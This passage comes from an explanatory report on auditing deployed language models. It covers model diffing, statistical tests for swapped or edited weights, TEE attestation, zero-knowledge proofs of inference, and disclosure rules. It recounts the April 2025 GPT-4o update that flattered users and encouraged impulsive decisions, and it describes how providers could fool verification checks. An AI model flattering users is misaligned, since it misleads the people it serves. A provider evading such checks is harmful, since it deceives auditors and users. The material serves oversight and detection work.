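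Outsiders can ask two versions the same varied questions and have a language model describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that works in four steps:

1. Both versions answer 1,000 prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers.
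3. A program groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. A judge checks each sentence against answers to 500 new prompts.

The judge's results give a frequency and an accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts where the described behaviour appears more strongly in one answer than in the other, and accuracy is how often the sentence points to the right version on those prompts. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the sentence about harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) and was right on all of them (an accuracy of 100%).

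The researchers compared this with a method that runs both sets of answers through a separate "reader" model and looks for features that appear more often in one set. The two methods did about equally well on frequency and accuracy, but the simple one gave more useful descriptions. For example, it produced "uses tables" where the feature-based method produced "more pipe characters and hyphens".

They then applied both methods to a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These style changes are harmless, but they show that outsiders can find undocumented differences between versions of a commercial model without access to its weights.

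### Agents that write their own questions

A fixed set of prompts can miss a rare change. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team published a method in which an AI agent writes its own prompts to compare two models. The agent can request up to five parallel samples from both models at a time, study the answers and decide what to ask next, for up to ten turns. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to be wary of small samples. At the end, it must report a difference with evidence or say that it found none. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

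When the two models were identical, the agents raised only a few false alarms. The team expects there would be even fewer if a second agent checked each finding.

The agents found differences between real models that no standard test would cover. For example, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro and found that one often added suicide helplines when it refused a request about weapons, while the other added them only when the user had mentioned self-harm. One of two Flash models they compared kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne".

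To test the agents on known differences, the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under certain conditions. In one test, the copy replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words, and an agent reported that it did so for prompts under about 175 characters. In another, the copy avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, and an agent worked out this rule too. The agents were generally better at identifying what had changed than the conditions that triggered it. The hardest conditions to find were those that none of the starting prompts met, such as a spelling mistake, because the agent had to come across them on its own. In one such run, the agent reported only an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

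An altered fact is much like a hidden behaviour with an extremely rare condition. The model outputs "Lyon" only if somebody asks about Morell's birthplace, and an agent has no reason to ask. If it does ask, having both versions helps greatly, because "Lyon" looks like a normal answer until the agent compares it with the original model's answer, "Turin". The team found a similar advantage with subtle changes of style, where agents with two models almost always did better than agents with one. In one test, an agent with both models noticed that they indented code differently. An agent with only the altered model missed this and reported instead that all the cats and dogs in the model's stories were called Barnaby.

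### Real differences, but not the intended one

The agents failed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman, for instance when the user asks what to wear to a wedding. The agents reported that the altered model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to point out that it was an AI. The findings that the team spot-checked seemed to be true, but the agents missed the assumption about gender.

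Google DeepMind argues that the test model was at fault, not the agents. Fine-tuning had caused many changes, some more noticeable than the intended one, and had left the model slightly "lobotomized". That is a fair objection to using such a model as a benchmark, since the agents had correctly found differences. But an auditor would face the same problem, because a new release of a commercial model also changes in many ways at once, and the other changes would make it harder to notice a fact that someone had altered.

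Kempf and colleagues tested two methods, and both missed the same trained-in assumption. They give a different reason for this, which is that few of their prompts could have brought the assumption out, and even with those the model showed it rarely and inconsistently. The assumption was never stated in words in their dataset. This can only partly explain why the agents missed it, since they could have asked about weddings but also needed some reason to think of gender.

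### One changed fact among many differences

Unlike a broad change in manner or values, which appears in the answers to many prompts, a changed fact may appear in almost none. If a model gives harmful advice in 3.4% of its answers, 1,000 prompts would produce about 34 examples, enough for a program to recognise a pattern. If one prompt in a million concerns Morell's birthplace, the chance that 1,000 prompts include any that do is 0.1%. The method would probably still miss a single example, because it looks for differences that recur.

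The exception is an alteration with side effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B with a copy altered by ten successive ROME edits. For each group of related prompts, one language model proposed a difference between the two versions' answers, and a second model tried to use that description to tell which version had written new answers. The researchers did the same for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and one trained on DeepSeek's written reasoning. The table shows the average number of descriptions that passed this test over three runs.

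| Change | Statements about personality and values | Openings of sentences, mostly about people and groups | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 15 |

The edited model often ignored the prompt and wrote about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, sometimes describing entertainers as politicians. One of the ten edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. The prompts weren't about the edited facts, so in this case an outsider could have discovered the subject of an edit from the answers alone. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change.

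An auditor shouldn't expect the same from a single careful edit. Repeated ROME edits do increasing damage to a model, and the study didn't test newer methods such as AlphaEdit. The Harry Potter results also depended heavily on the prompts, since the same model looked unchanged on one set and worse on another. Even for the ROME edits, the finding "writes about Albania" is only a lead, and the auditor still has to ask the model about Albanian facts to find the false one.

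A direct way to apply diffing to facts would be to replace the varied conversations with a large number of factual questions. A program could write one question for each of 100,000 encyclopedia entries and ask both versions all of them. At the prices and lengths assumed for the canary set, this would cost about $44. If 5,000 of the answers differed, asking each version those questions nine more times would cost another $20 and remove nearly all the differences due to chance. The program could then keep only the questions that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong.

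That list would still contain the new version's ordinary errors. It would include Morell only if she had an entry and the program happened to ask where she was born rather than what she built. Without access to the old version, the program would also need a reference sample of all 100,000 answers.

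## Checking which weights are answering

Suppose an auditor finds that a model still gives Ada Morell's birthplace as Turin. This does not help users if the endpoint serves different weights. A provider might switch to a cheaper model, a reseller might sell one model under another's name, or an intruder might swap in an edited copy.

A checker has to run the audited model on another computer and test whether its answers and the endpoint's are statistically alike. The text itself may differ even at temperature 0, because different chips and serving software are enough to change it. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared outputs from two open models on 100 questions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the text from commercial services never exactly matched their own.

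### Ranking answers against a trusted copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of which weights are answering that needs one request per question. The checker must be able to run a trusted copy of the model, which usually means the developer has published the weights.

1. The checker sends an ordinary question to the endpoint once and has the trusted copy answer it 100 times.
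2. A program scores each answer by how unusual its tokens are. It looks up each token's position in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of these positions. The top token adds 0 and the fifth adds about 1.6.
3. The program works out what share of the 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. After 100 questions, it tests whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

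If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and could land anywhere in the ranking. A different model tends to choose tokens that the trusted copy considers unlikely, so the shares bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures this unevenness:

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

where n is the number of questions and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest share. With four questions, shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, while shares of 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.66. With 100 questions, a value above about 0.46 has a p-value below 0.05.

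Zhu and colleagues also tested endpoints that mixed answers from the right model and a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over every mixture from 0% to 100% substitute. A test that couldn't tell the two models apart would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate. Their test scored 0.86 to 0.90 when the substitute had a hidden system prompt to ignore its safety training, 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit quantization, and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit quantization. When the same model ran on a different type of chip, the test raised false alarms in 6% to 9% of trials.

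The test flagged Llama 3.2 3B on two commercial services, Nebius and Novita, in more than 96% of trials. It rarely flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service. Model Equality Testing flagged that model every time, but only because the service left out a space at the start of each answer.

### Allowing for honest differences

Zhu and colleagues used the same temperature and other settings for both models, but a checker often doesn't know a provider's settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *API-TAIL*. Honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalise repeated words and add default system prompts, usually without documenting it. These choices make all of an endpoint's answers somewhat more or less predictable, but if a provider secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, most answers stay normal and a few stand out.

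API-TAIL gives each answer a score for how much more surprising it is than the claimed model's own answers would be:

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability at temperature T. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal the model would produce at that point. If an answer's surprisals add up to 60, the means to 40 and the variances to 25, then z = (60 − 40)/√25 = 4.

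The program tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and chooses the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 answers from the claimed model would include 0.27 of these on average. To set a realistic threshold, the researchers ran the claimed model themselves with 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and used the combination that produced the most answers above 3. This gave limits of 5 to 8 answers in 200.

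On 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, 200 requests were enough to detect the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. In the cases where the researchers compared the two tests, the rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitutions when its threshold was set for the same range of honest settings.

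API-TAIL performed worst against Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the two models. When Qwen3.6-27B was served from its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the detection rate was at most 7%, even with a quarter of the answers substituted. A copy of the right model with one edited fact would be far closer to the original than Qwen3.6-27B is.

One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL also flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. The flag may be useful to someone worried about altered answers, but it isn't evidence of different weights.

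### Using obscure facts as a fingerprint

A checker without a copy of the weights can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official endpoint. Fang and colleagues designed KBF for this, using obscure questions that the official model answers consistently. Most have numerical answers, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.

Once the questions are ready, the program sends them all to the official endpoint again and measures how often the new answers differ from the recorded ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, they differed on 4.3% of 681 questions. Because the true rate could be higher, the program uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 6.4% here. It then sends the same questions to the reseller and calculates how likely so many mismatches would be at that rate. A reseller of Opus 4.6 would fail at a mismatch rate of about 8%.

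In tests on 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another of similar or lower price. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged endpoints, or in 28 more in September 2026. It also worked with added role instructions, retrieved text and higher temperatures. Once the questions exist, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

It was weaker in three other situations:

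- It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the hidden model was more expensive than the advertised one.
- It accepted all nine quantized endpoints tested. This suits a buyer who wants no false accusations, but not someone who needs exactly the same weights.
- When a simulated reseller substituted only some of the answers, two rounds of questions reached a 95% detection rate only once the share was between 15% and 55%, depending on the models.

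Fang and colleagues also audited 42 endpoints on 11 reseller platforms and found 12 that didn't match the official model. Ten of these were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers don't say the resellers cheated, because the audit can't identify the cause of a mismatch. The official model can also change after the checker records its answers. GLM-5 no longer matched its recorded answers after about six months, so an honest reseller of GLM-5 could have failed an audit.

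KBF compares a reseller's endpoint with the official one, so it can't detect an alteration by the developer, which would affect both. It also wouldn't detect a single edited fact in a reseller's copy. Even if Morell's birthplace were among the 681 questions, a different answer would raise the mismatch rate by only 0.15 percentage points.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash can reveal a change to a single number in the weights. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A model with 8 billion weights at 16-bit precision takes up 16 GB, which an ordinary server can hash in well under a minute.

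An edit to Morell's birthplace would therefore change the hash completely, but a harmless change, such as splitting the weights into more files, would too. The auditor should hash exactly the files the provider will serve, including the tokenizer and settings.

The auditor then writes a short statement, such as "We examined the model with hash 7c1e… in November 2026", and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since.

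A dishonest auditor, or someone who stole the key, could still sign one hash for the public and another for a particular customer. Recording the statements in a public log makes this much harder to hide. The log's operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing an old entry would change the root. Proving that a particular entry is in a log of a million takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites.

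Someone still has to watch the log for suspicious entries, and users have to compare roots to check that everyone sees the same log. Even then, a provider could publish the right hash and load a different file.

### Attestation by the serving hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine's software can't read or change. NVIDIA offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Attestation lets a user check what is running inside:

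1. As the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software before running it and stores the results, called measurements, where the software can't rewrite them.
2. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds that hash to the record.
3. The user's software sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurements and a new encryption key that belongs to the TEE. The chip's manufacturer has certified the key that signs the report.
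4. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurements with the published ones and encrypts the question so that only this TEE can read it.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The encryption key prevents it from attesting one machine and answering from another.

The second step works only if the serving program hashes the weights, because the report doesn't cover them otherwise. Cai and colleagues point out that users need trustworthy hashes of both the weights and the software, and that the software should be open source. Otherwise, a matching measurement shows only that the machine is running the same unknown program as before.

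Cai and colleagues measured how much a TEE slows Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced total output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or by about 3%. With one request at a time, it reduced output by 15%. The delay before the first token rose by 9% to 16%, or about 6 to 11 milliseconds.

Physical access is a more serious problem. NVIDIA's own white paper says its protection doesn't cover "sophisticated physical attacks", according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the company noze. This matters because the provider or government that a user wants to check may own the building where the chip is.

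Attestation is still uncommon in commercial AI services. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a key server releases keys only to a machine with the right measurements, but they called it an early sketch. noze says that a business using AI services today can usually show an auditor only a log of its requests, and that Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't keep one by default. Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from its devices. Apple publishes measurements of the server software in a public log, and the devices send requests only to servers whose measurements match the log.

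### Checking individual answers

An auditor who has the weights can also check an answer after the provider has sent it. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the auditor can process all the tokens in the finished text together, while a model has to write them one at a time.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a scheme in which the provider saves a code of the model's internal activity with each answer. The code takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The auditor runs the same text through the trusted weights and compares the resulting activity with the saved code, allowing for small rounding differences. In the paper's tests, the scheme detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

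The code shows that the genuine weights processed the text, but not that they generated it. A dishonest provider could generate "Lyon" with an edited model, then run the finished answer through the genuine weights to produce a valid code.

Token-DiFR, one of two checks in *DiFR* (2025), compares the deployed model's tokens with those the trusted copy chooses. It requires the random seed, the number that fixes the random part of token selection. With the same seed, the trusted copy should nearly always choose the same tokens, except where two are almost tied. If the trusted copy strongly favours "Turin", an answer of "Lyon" would be a clear mismatch.

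The method reliably detects a wrong set-up from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which is 50 to 100 answers of 100 tokens each. At that size it tests the batch as a whole, so one odd token isn't proof. The other check, Activation-DiFR, compares internal activity and can detect small quantization errors from as little as one token, without needing the seed. *DiFR* recommends using both checks when the stakes are highest. Using both would also make the trick with the genuine weights harder.

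The provider has to cooperate by saving the codes or revealing the seeds. If the weights are secret, users also have to send their conversations to an auditor who has the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that particular weights produced an answer, even to someone who doesn't have the weights or trust the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights, much like a hash. After answering, it expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations linking the commitment, the prompt and the answer, and produces a proof that the equations hold. The checker tests the proof at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

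For years this was too slow for large models, but it has quickly become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed more than six minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives timings for another system, DeepProve, on the much smaller GPT-2 Large, using an ordinary processor. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a rival and also gives figures for FlashProve.

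| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 s | 183 kB |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s | Not given |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s | 18.8 MB per request |

Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A user can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

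Sable's proofs cover every token of an answer, as well as the random draws and the point where the answer ends. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs could expose the whole model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default it checks only one token, the most likely one after a given text. It can optionally check every token of a stored answer by a looser standard, but it doesn't check the random draws, and a shortened answer still passes.

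Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies from machine to machine. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, this version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the original ranks "212" only slightly above "40", the whole-number version might answer "40". The auditor therefore has to examine the version that the provider will serve and prove.

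*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by proving the calculations of ordinary serving software, including random sampling. It's much slower so far. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* saves time by checking less. The provider records its calculation and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds, but the checker sees only a small part of the calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work into separate proofs, each under 4 kB, for the parts of each layer.

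A provider doesn't have to prove every answer if it can't predict which ones users will challenge. Suppose it commits to each answer and the full prompt first, and users then demand proofs for a random sample. If 10% of the answers come from the wrong weights, 29 challenges have a 95% chance of exposing at least one:

$$1-0.9^{29}\approx 0.953$$

At Sable's price, that would cost less than $2. Random challenges would rarely catch a provider that uses edited weights only for questions about Ada Morell, because almost nobody asks about her. A user who cares about her birthplace should ask for a proof for that answer.

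The proof also covers only the part of the system that the equations describe. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that earlier systems proved only the model's core calculation, so a provider could invent web search results and pass them to the model. Similarly, if a hidden system prompt tells the model to answer "40", the provider can give a valid proof that the committed weights produced "40" from that prompt.

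### From a signed hash to a verified answer

This table shows how the evidence could fit together for a question about the Velmar Dam with a TEE. The last column lists what the user still has to take on trust.

| Step | What it establishes | Where trust remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The auditor tests the weights, hashes them and signs a statement | Which file the auditor vouches for | The auditor is competent and honest, and nobody has stolen the signing key |
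| 2. The auditor enters the statement in a public log | Everyone can see the same hash | People watch the log and compare its roots |
| 3. The provider starts the TEE, which measures the serving program | Which program is running | The program has no hidden flaw, and its published source code matches the measured version |
| 4. The program loads the weights and adds their hash to the record | Which weights are in use | The program hashes the copy it really uses and doesn't change it later |
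| 5. The chip signs a report, and the user's software compares it with the log | The audited weights are inside this TEE | The chip's maker has kept its keys safe, and nobody has attacked the chip physically |
| 6. The user's software encrypts the question and gets the answer "212" | The answer came from this TEE | The user's software is genuine, and nothing unmeasured has influenced the answer |

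Running the checks in steps 5 and 6 on the provider's web page gives weak assurance, because the provider could make the page show a green tick whatever the report contains. The user should get the checking software from someone else, preferably the auditor or an open-source project.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace steps 3 to 5. The auditor would sign the commitment to the weights, and the user would check that the proof refers to it. With Sable, anyone can recompute this commitment for a published model. The user would no longer have to trust the chip's maker or worry about physical attacks, but would have to trust the proof system's mathematics and code. Anthropic's team has computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but the programs that implement it have had only ordinary testing.

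If every check succeeds and the answer is "40", the weights are the ones the auditor examined, but they may have contained the false death toll from the start, and the auditor may never have asked about it. Attestation does not test whether what the weights contain is true, so it would also succeed for a model whose developer had trained it on thousands of false articles before the audit.

A system prompt may also have told the model to give a different number when it would otherwise have answered "212". To rule this out, the serving program has to measure the system prompt, filter rules and router settings too, and the log has to include their hashes. The provider would then need to add a log entry whenever it changed any of them. If a company rewrites its system prompt every few weeks, these entries would show when to ask the question again.

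Web search is harder to cover because pages change all the time and nobody can approve them in advance. The program inside the TEE could instead sign the passages it gave the model and return them with the answer. If one of them came from the first morning's newspaper report, the user could see where the "40" came from.

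## What developers disclose and what rules require

A checker who finds a change still has to compare it with what the operator announced. Some developers publish dated tables of model names, others publish a sentence about "bug fixes", and the law rarely requires more.

### What developers publish when a model changes

| Document | When it usually appears | Would it reveal a new death toll for the Velmar Dam? |
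|---|---|---|
| Release notes | With most announced updates | Only if the developer chose to mention it |
| Dated version name | With a new model | No, but it shows that there is a new version |
| System card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) | With major launches | Very unlikely |
| Published system prompt | At some companies, after a rewrite | Yes, if the change is an instruction in the prompt |
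| Retirement notice | Days to months before a model disappears | No, but it warns checkers to record the old answers |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover more than two years of changes, mostly to ChatGPT. In August 2024 the company announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but said it couldn't describe exactly how the answers differed because measuring such differences was still a research problem. That November, it announced an update to GPT-4o mini and said only who would get it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o again in March 2025, Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet", though OpenAI's page now has a longer entry for that day.

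Recent entries contain more detail, but mainly about style. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends", which may mean fewer refusals, but it did not say which subjects were affected. In January 2025 OpenAI extended GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, so readers could expect new answers about those seven months. This is the closest any entry comes to announcing a change in knowledge. No entry up to August 2026 names a specific fact on which a model's answer changed.

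In one of the most useful entries, dated February 4, 2026, OpenAI explained that it had shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10 because users preferred faster answers. It had also shortened the "Extended" setting by accident and was now restoring it. The entry gives dates, settings and reasons that a checker could compare with a change in factual answers, but OpenAI published it 25 days after the January 10 change.

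OpenAI also publishes changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In August 2026 it clarified how its models should handle false premises. That clarification might explain why a chatbot started correcting the question "Why did only 40 people die at Velmar?"

System cards are less useful for small updates. OpenAI writes them for big launches, yet it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of the model's release. Published system prompts, such as Anthropic's, can reveal more because anyone can compare two versions word by word. When OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's personality prompt in January 2026, its release notes described the new tone but didn't include the prompt's wording.

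Mistral AI puts the year and month in its model names, so `mistral-large-2512` is from December 2025. Its changelog also labels each entry as a model release, an API update or something else. OpenAI warned developers in late 2026 that the snapshot behind one of its models "will be regularly updated", so a checker can't assume that the model's name refers to a fixed version. Developers can also change which models a product uses. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT's voice mode became able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions.

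Notice of retirement also varies. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 15 for GPT-4o, which stayed available through the API. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A user who reopened an old chat and repeated a question could therefore get an answer from a different model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

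On April 25, 2025, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it had improved when GPT-4o saves memories and how it solves science and maths problems, and had made "subtle changes to the way it responds". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was available in ChatGPT but not the API, and that OpenAI had shared no new benchmark results.

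The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What its release notes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| April 24–25 | Rolled out the update | "Subtle changes", among other improvements |
| Late on April 27 | Changed the system prompt to limit the damage | No entry |
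| April 28–29 | Restored the earlier version | A reversal because of "overly agreeable responses" |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users did. Two people who asked the same question that week could easily have got answers from different versions, and the release notes would not have explained all the differences.

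On May 2, 2025, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had not announced the update proactively and that its notes had contained too little information. It also gave a fuller list of what had gone into the update, including fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, neither of which the original note had mentioned. The fresher data would have mattered most to someone checking facts.

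A better note couldn't have warned users about the flattery itself, because OpenAI had no test for it before launch, and its other tests and a small user trial looked good. But some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". If the company had disclosed that and the new training signal, users would have known what to look for.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates from then on and to explain their known limitations. About a month later, on June 6, it withdrew a version of o4-mini because its monitoring had found more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier, but the release notes have an entry only for the withdrawal.

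### Together AI's changelog

Together AI hosts other companies' models. On January 29, 2026, it replaced Mistral 7B with Ministral 3 14B. The border inputs used by Chauvin and colleagues showed only that something had changed, while Together AI's changelog gave both model names and the date.

Together AI's description of the replacement was less reliable than the date. The company called it one of several "same-lineage upgrades with compatible behavior", while Chauvin and colleagues called it "entirely different". The developer's own model list supports the researchers, because Mistral AI groups each model with its later versions but gives Mistral 7B and Ministral 3 14B separate entries.

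Together AI's *Deprecations* explains the policy behind such swaps. If a new version counts as an upgrade, which can include safety tuning or a "small data refresh", Together AI redirects requests to it after three days' notice. If changes to the safety policy or system prompt "noticeably affect outputs", the version counts as a new model, and users have to switch to it themselves. Under these rules, a version that refuses many more requests should get a new model name, but one that gives a new death toll for Velmar could keep the old name.

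Redirects can also follow one another quickly. Together AI redirected DeepSeek-V3 to a newer version on December 17, 2025, then redirected that version to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, 2026. A program that kept requesting DeepSeek-V3 could have reached three models within six weeks.

Even this changelog needs checking, because the company's list of active redirects still shows requests for the old Mistral model going to Ministral 3 14B. The company removed Ministral 3 14B from its shared service on February 25, less than four weeks after the swap. A checker should therefore save dated copies of such pages instead of relying on the current versions.

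### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Article 53 requires developers to "draw up and keep up-to-date" technical documentation, which regulators can request. This documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents, which should give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

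A decision to remove every text about dam disasters would arguably belong in the description of filtering, and a new ban on discussing a subject could count as a limitation. An edit to one death toll probably wouldn't be mentioned under either, and users wouldn't see the documents anyway.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its transparency chapter promise to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the old copies for ten years, so a regulator could compare them. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code.

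The EU rules are weaker for a host that edits someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the host normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A knowledge edit uses a tiny fraction of that, so it would not normally trigger those duties.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but a change to one matrix out of hundreds is very unlikely to qualify. A ban on a whole subject might have to appear among the restrictions if the developer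 makes it a condition of use, not just part of how the model behaves.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized modification of a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intruder changed Velmar's death toll to 40 and nobody was killed or injured as a result, the company wouldn't have to report it under that provision.

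New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation. Like the Californian law, it mainly concerns catastrophic harm. The reporting requirement would cover a false birthplace only if the falsehood counted as a critical safety incident.

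US rules on government purchasing come closest to addressing altered facts. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. At a minimum, agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report outputs that break these principles.

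A vendor that deliberately made its model answer "40" would break the first principle. A refusal is harder to classify because it isn't a false statement, though refusing only questions that embarrass one party would hardly be neutral. Neither principle requires the vendor to tell the public about a change. The government is both the customer and the judge of what is true, so the order offers little protection if the government wants the death toll altered. The order covers the models that agencies buy, so it may not restrain an agency that adds its own instructions afterwards, as somebody probably did with America.gov.

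### Should developers disclose changes to knowledge?

Disclosure would make most other checks easier. If the newsroom finds 30 changed answers after an update and the release notes explain 26 of them, it can spend its time on the other four. A written record also lets outsiders hold a company to what it said. If the company says it changed only the prompt but its weights have also changed, that is evidence of carelessness or deceit.

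Developers don't know most of what changes when they update a model. Nobody could have listed every answer that changed between GPT-4's two 2023 versions, for example. This is a good argument against requiring a complete list, but developers can still disclose deliberate changes, since whoever edits Ada Morell's birthplace or adds a line about dams to a system prompt knows what the change is for.

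Disclosure can also repeat a harm. If a chatbot has falsely accused an engineer of taking bribes, an entry that quoted the accusation would spread it further. The company could instead write that it had removed a false allegation about a private individual at that person's request.

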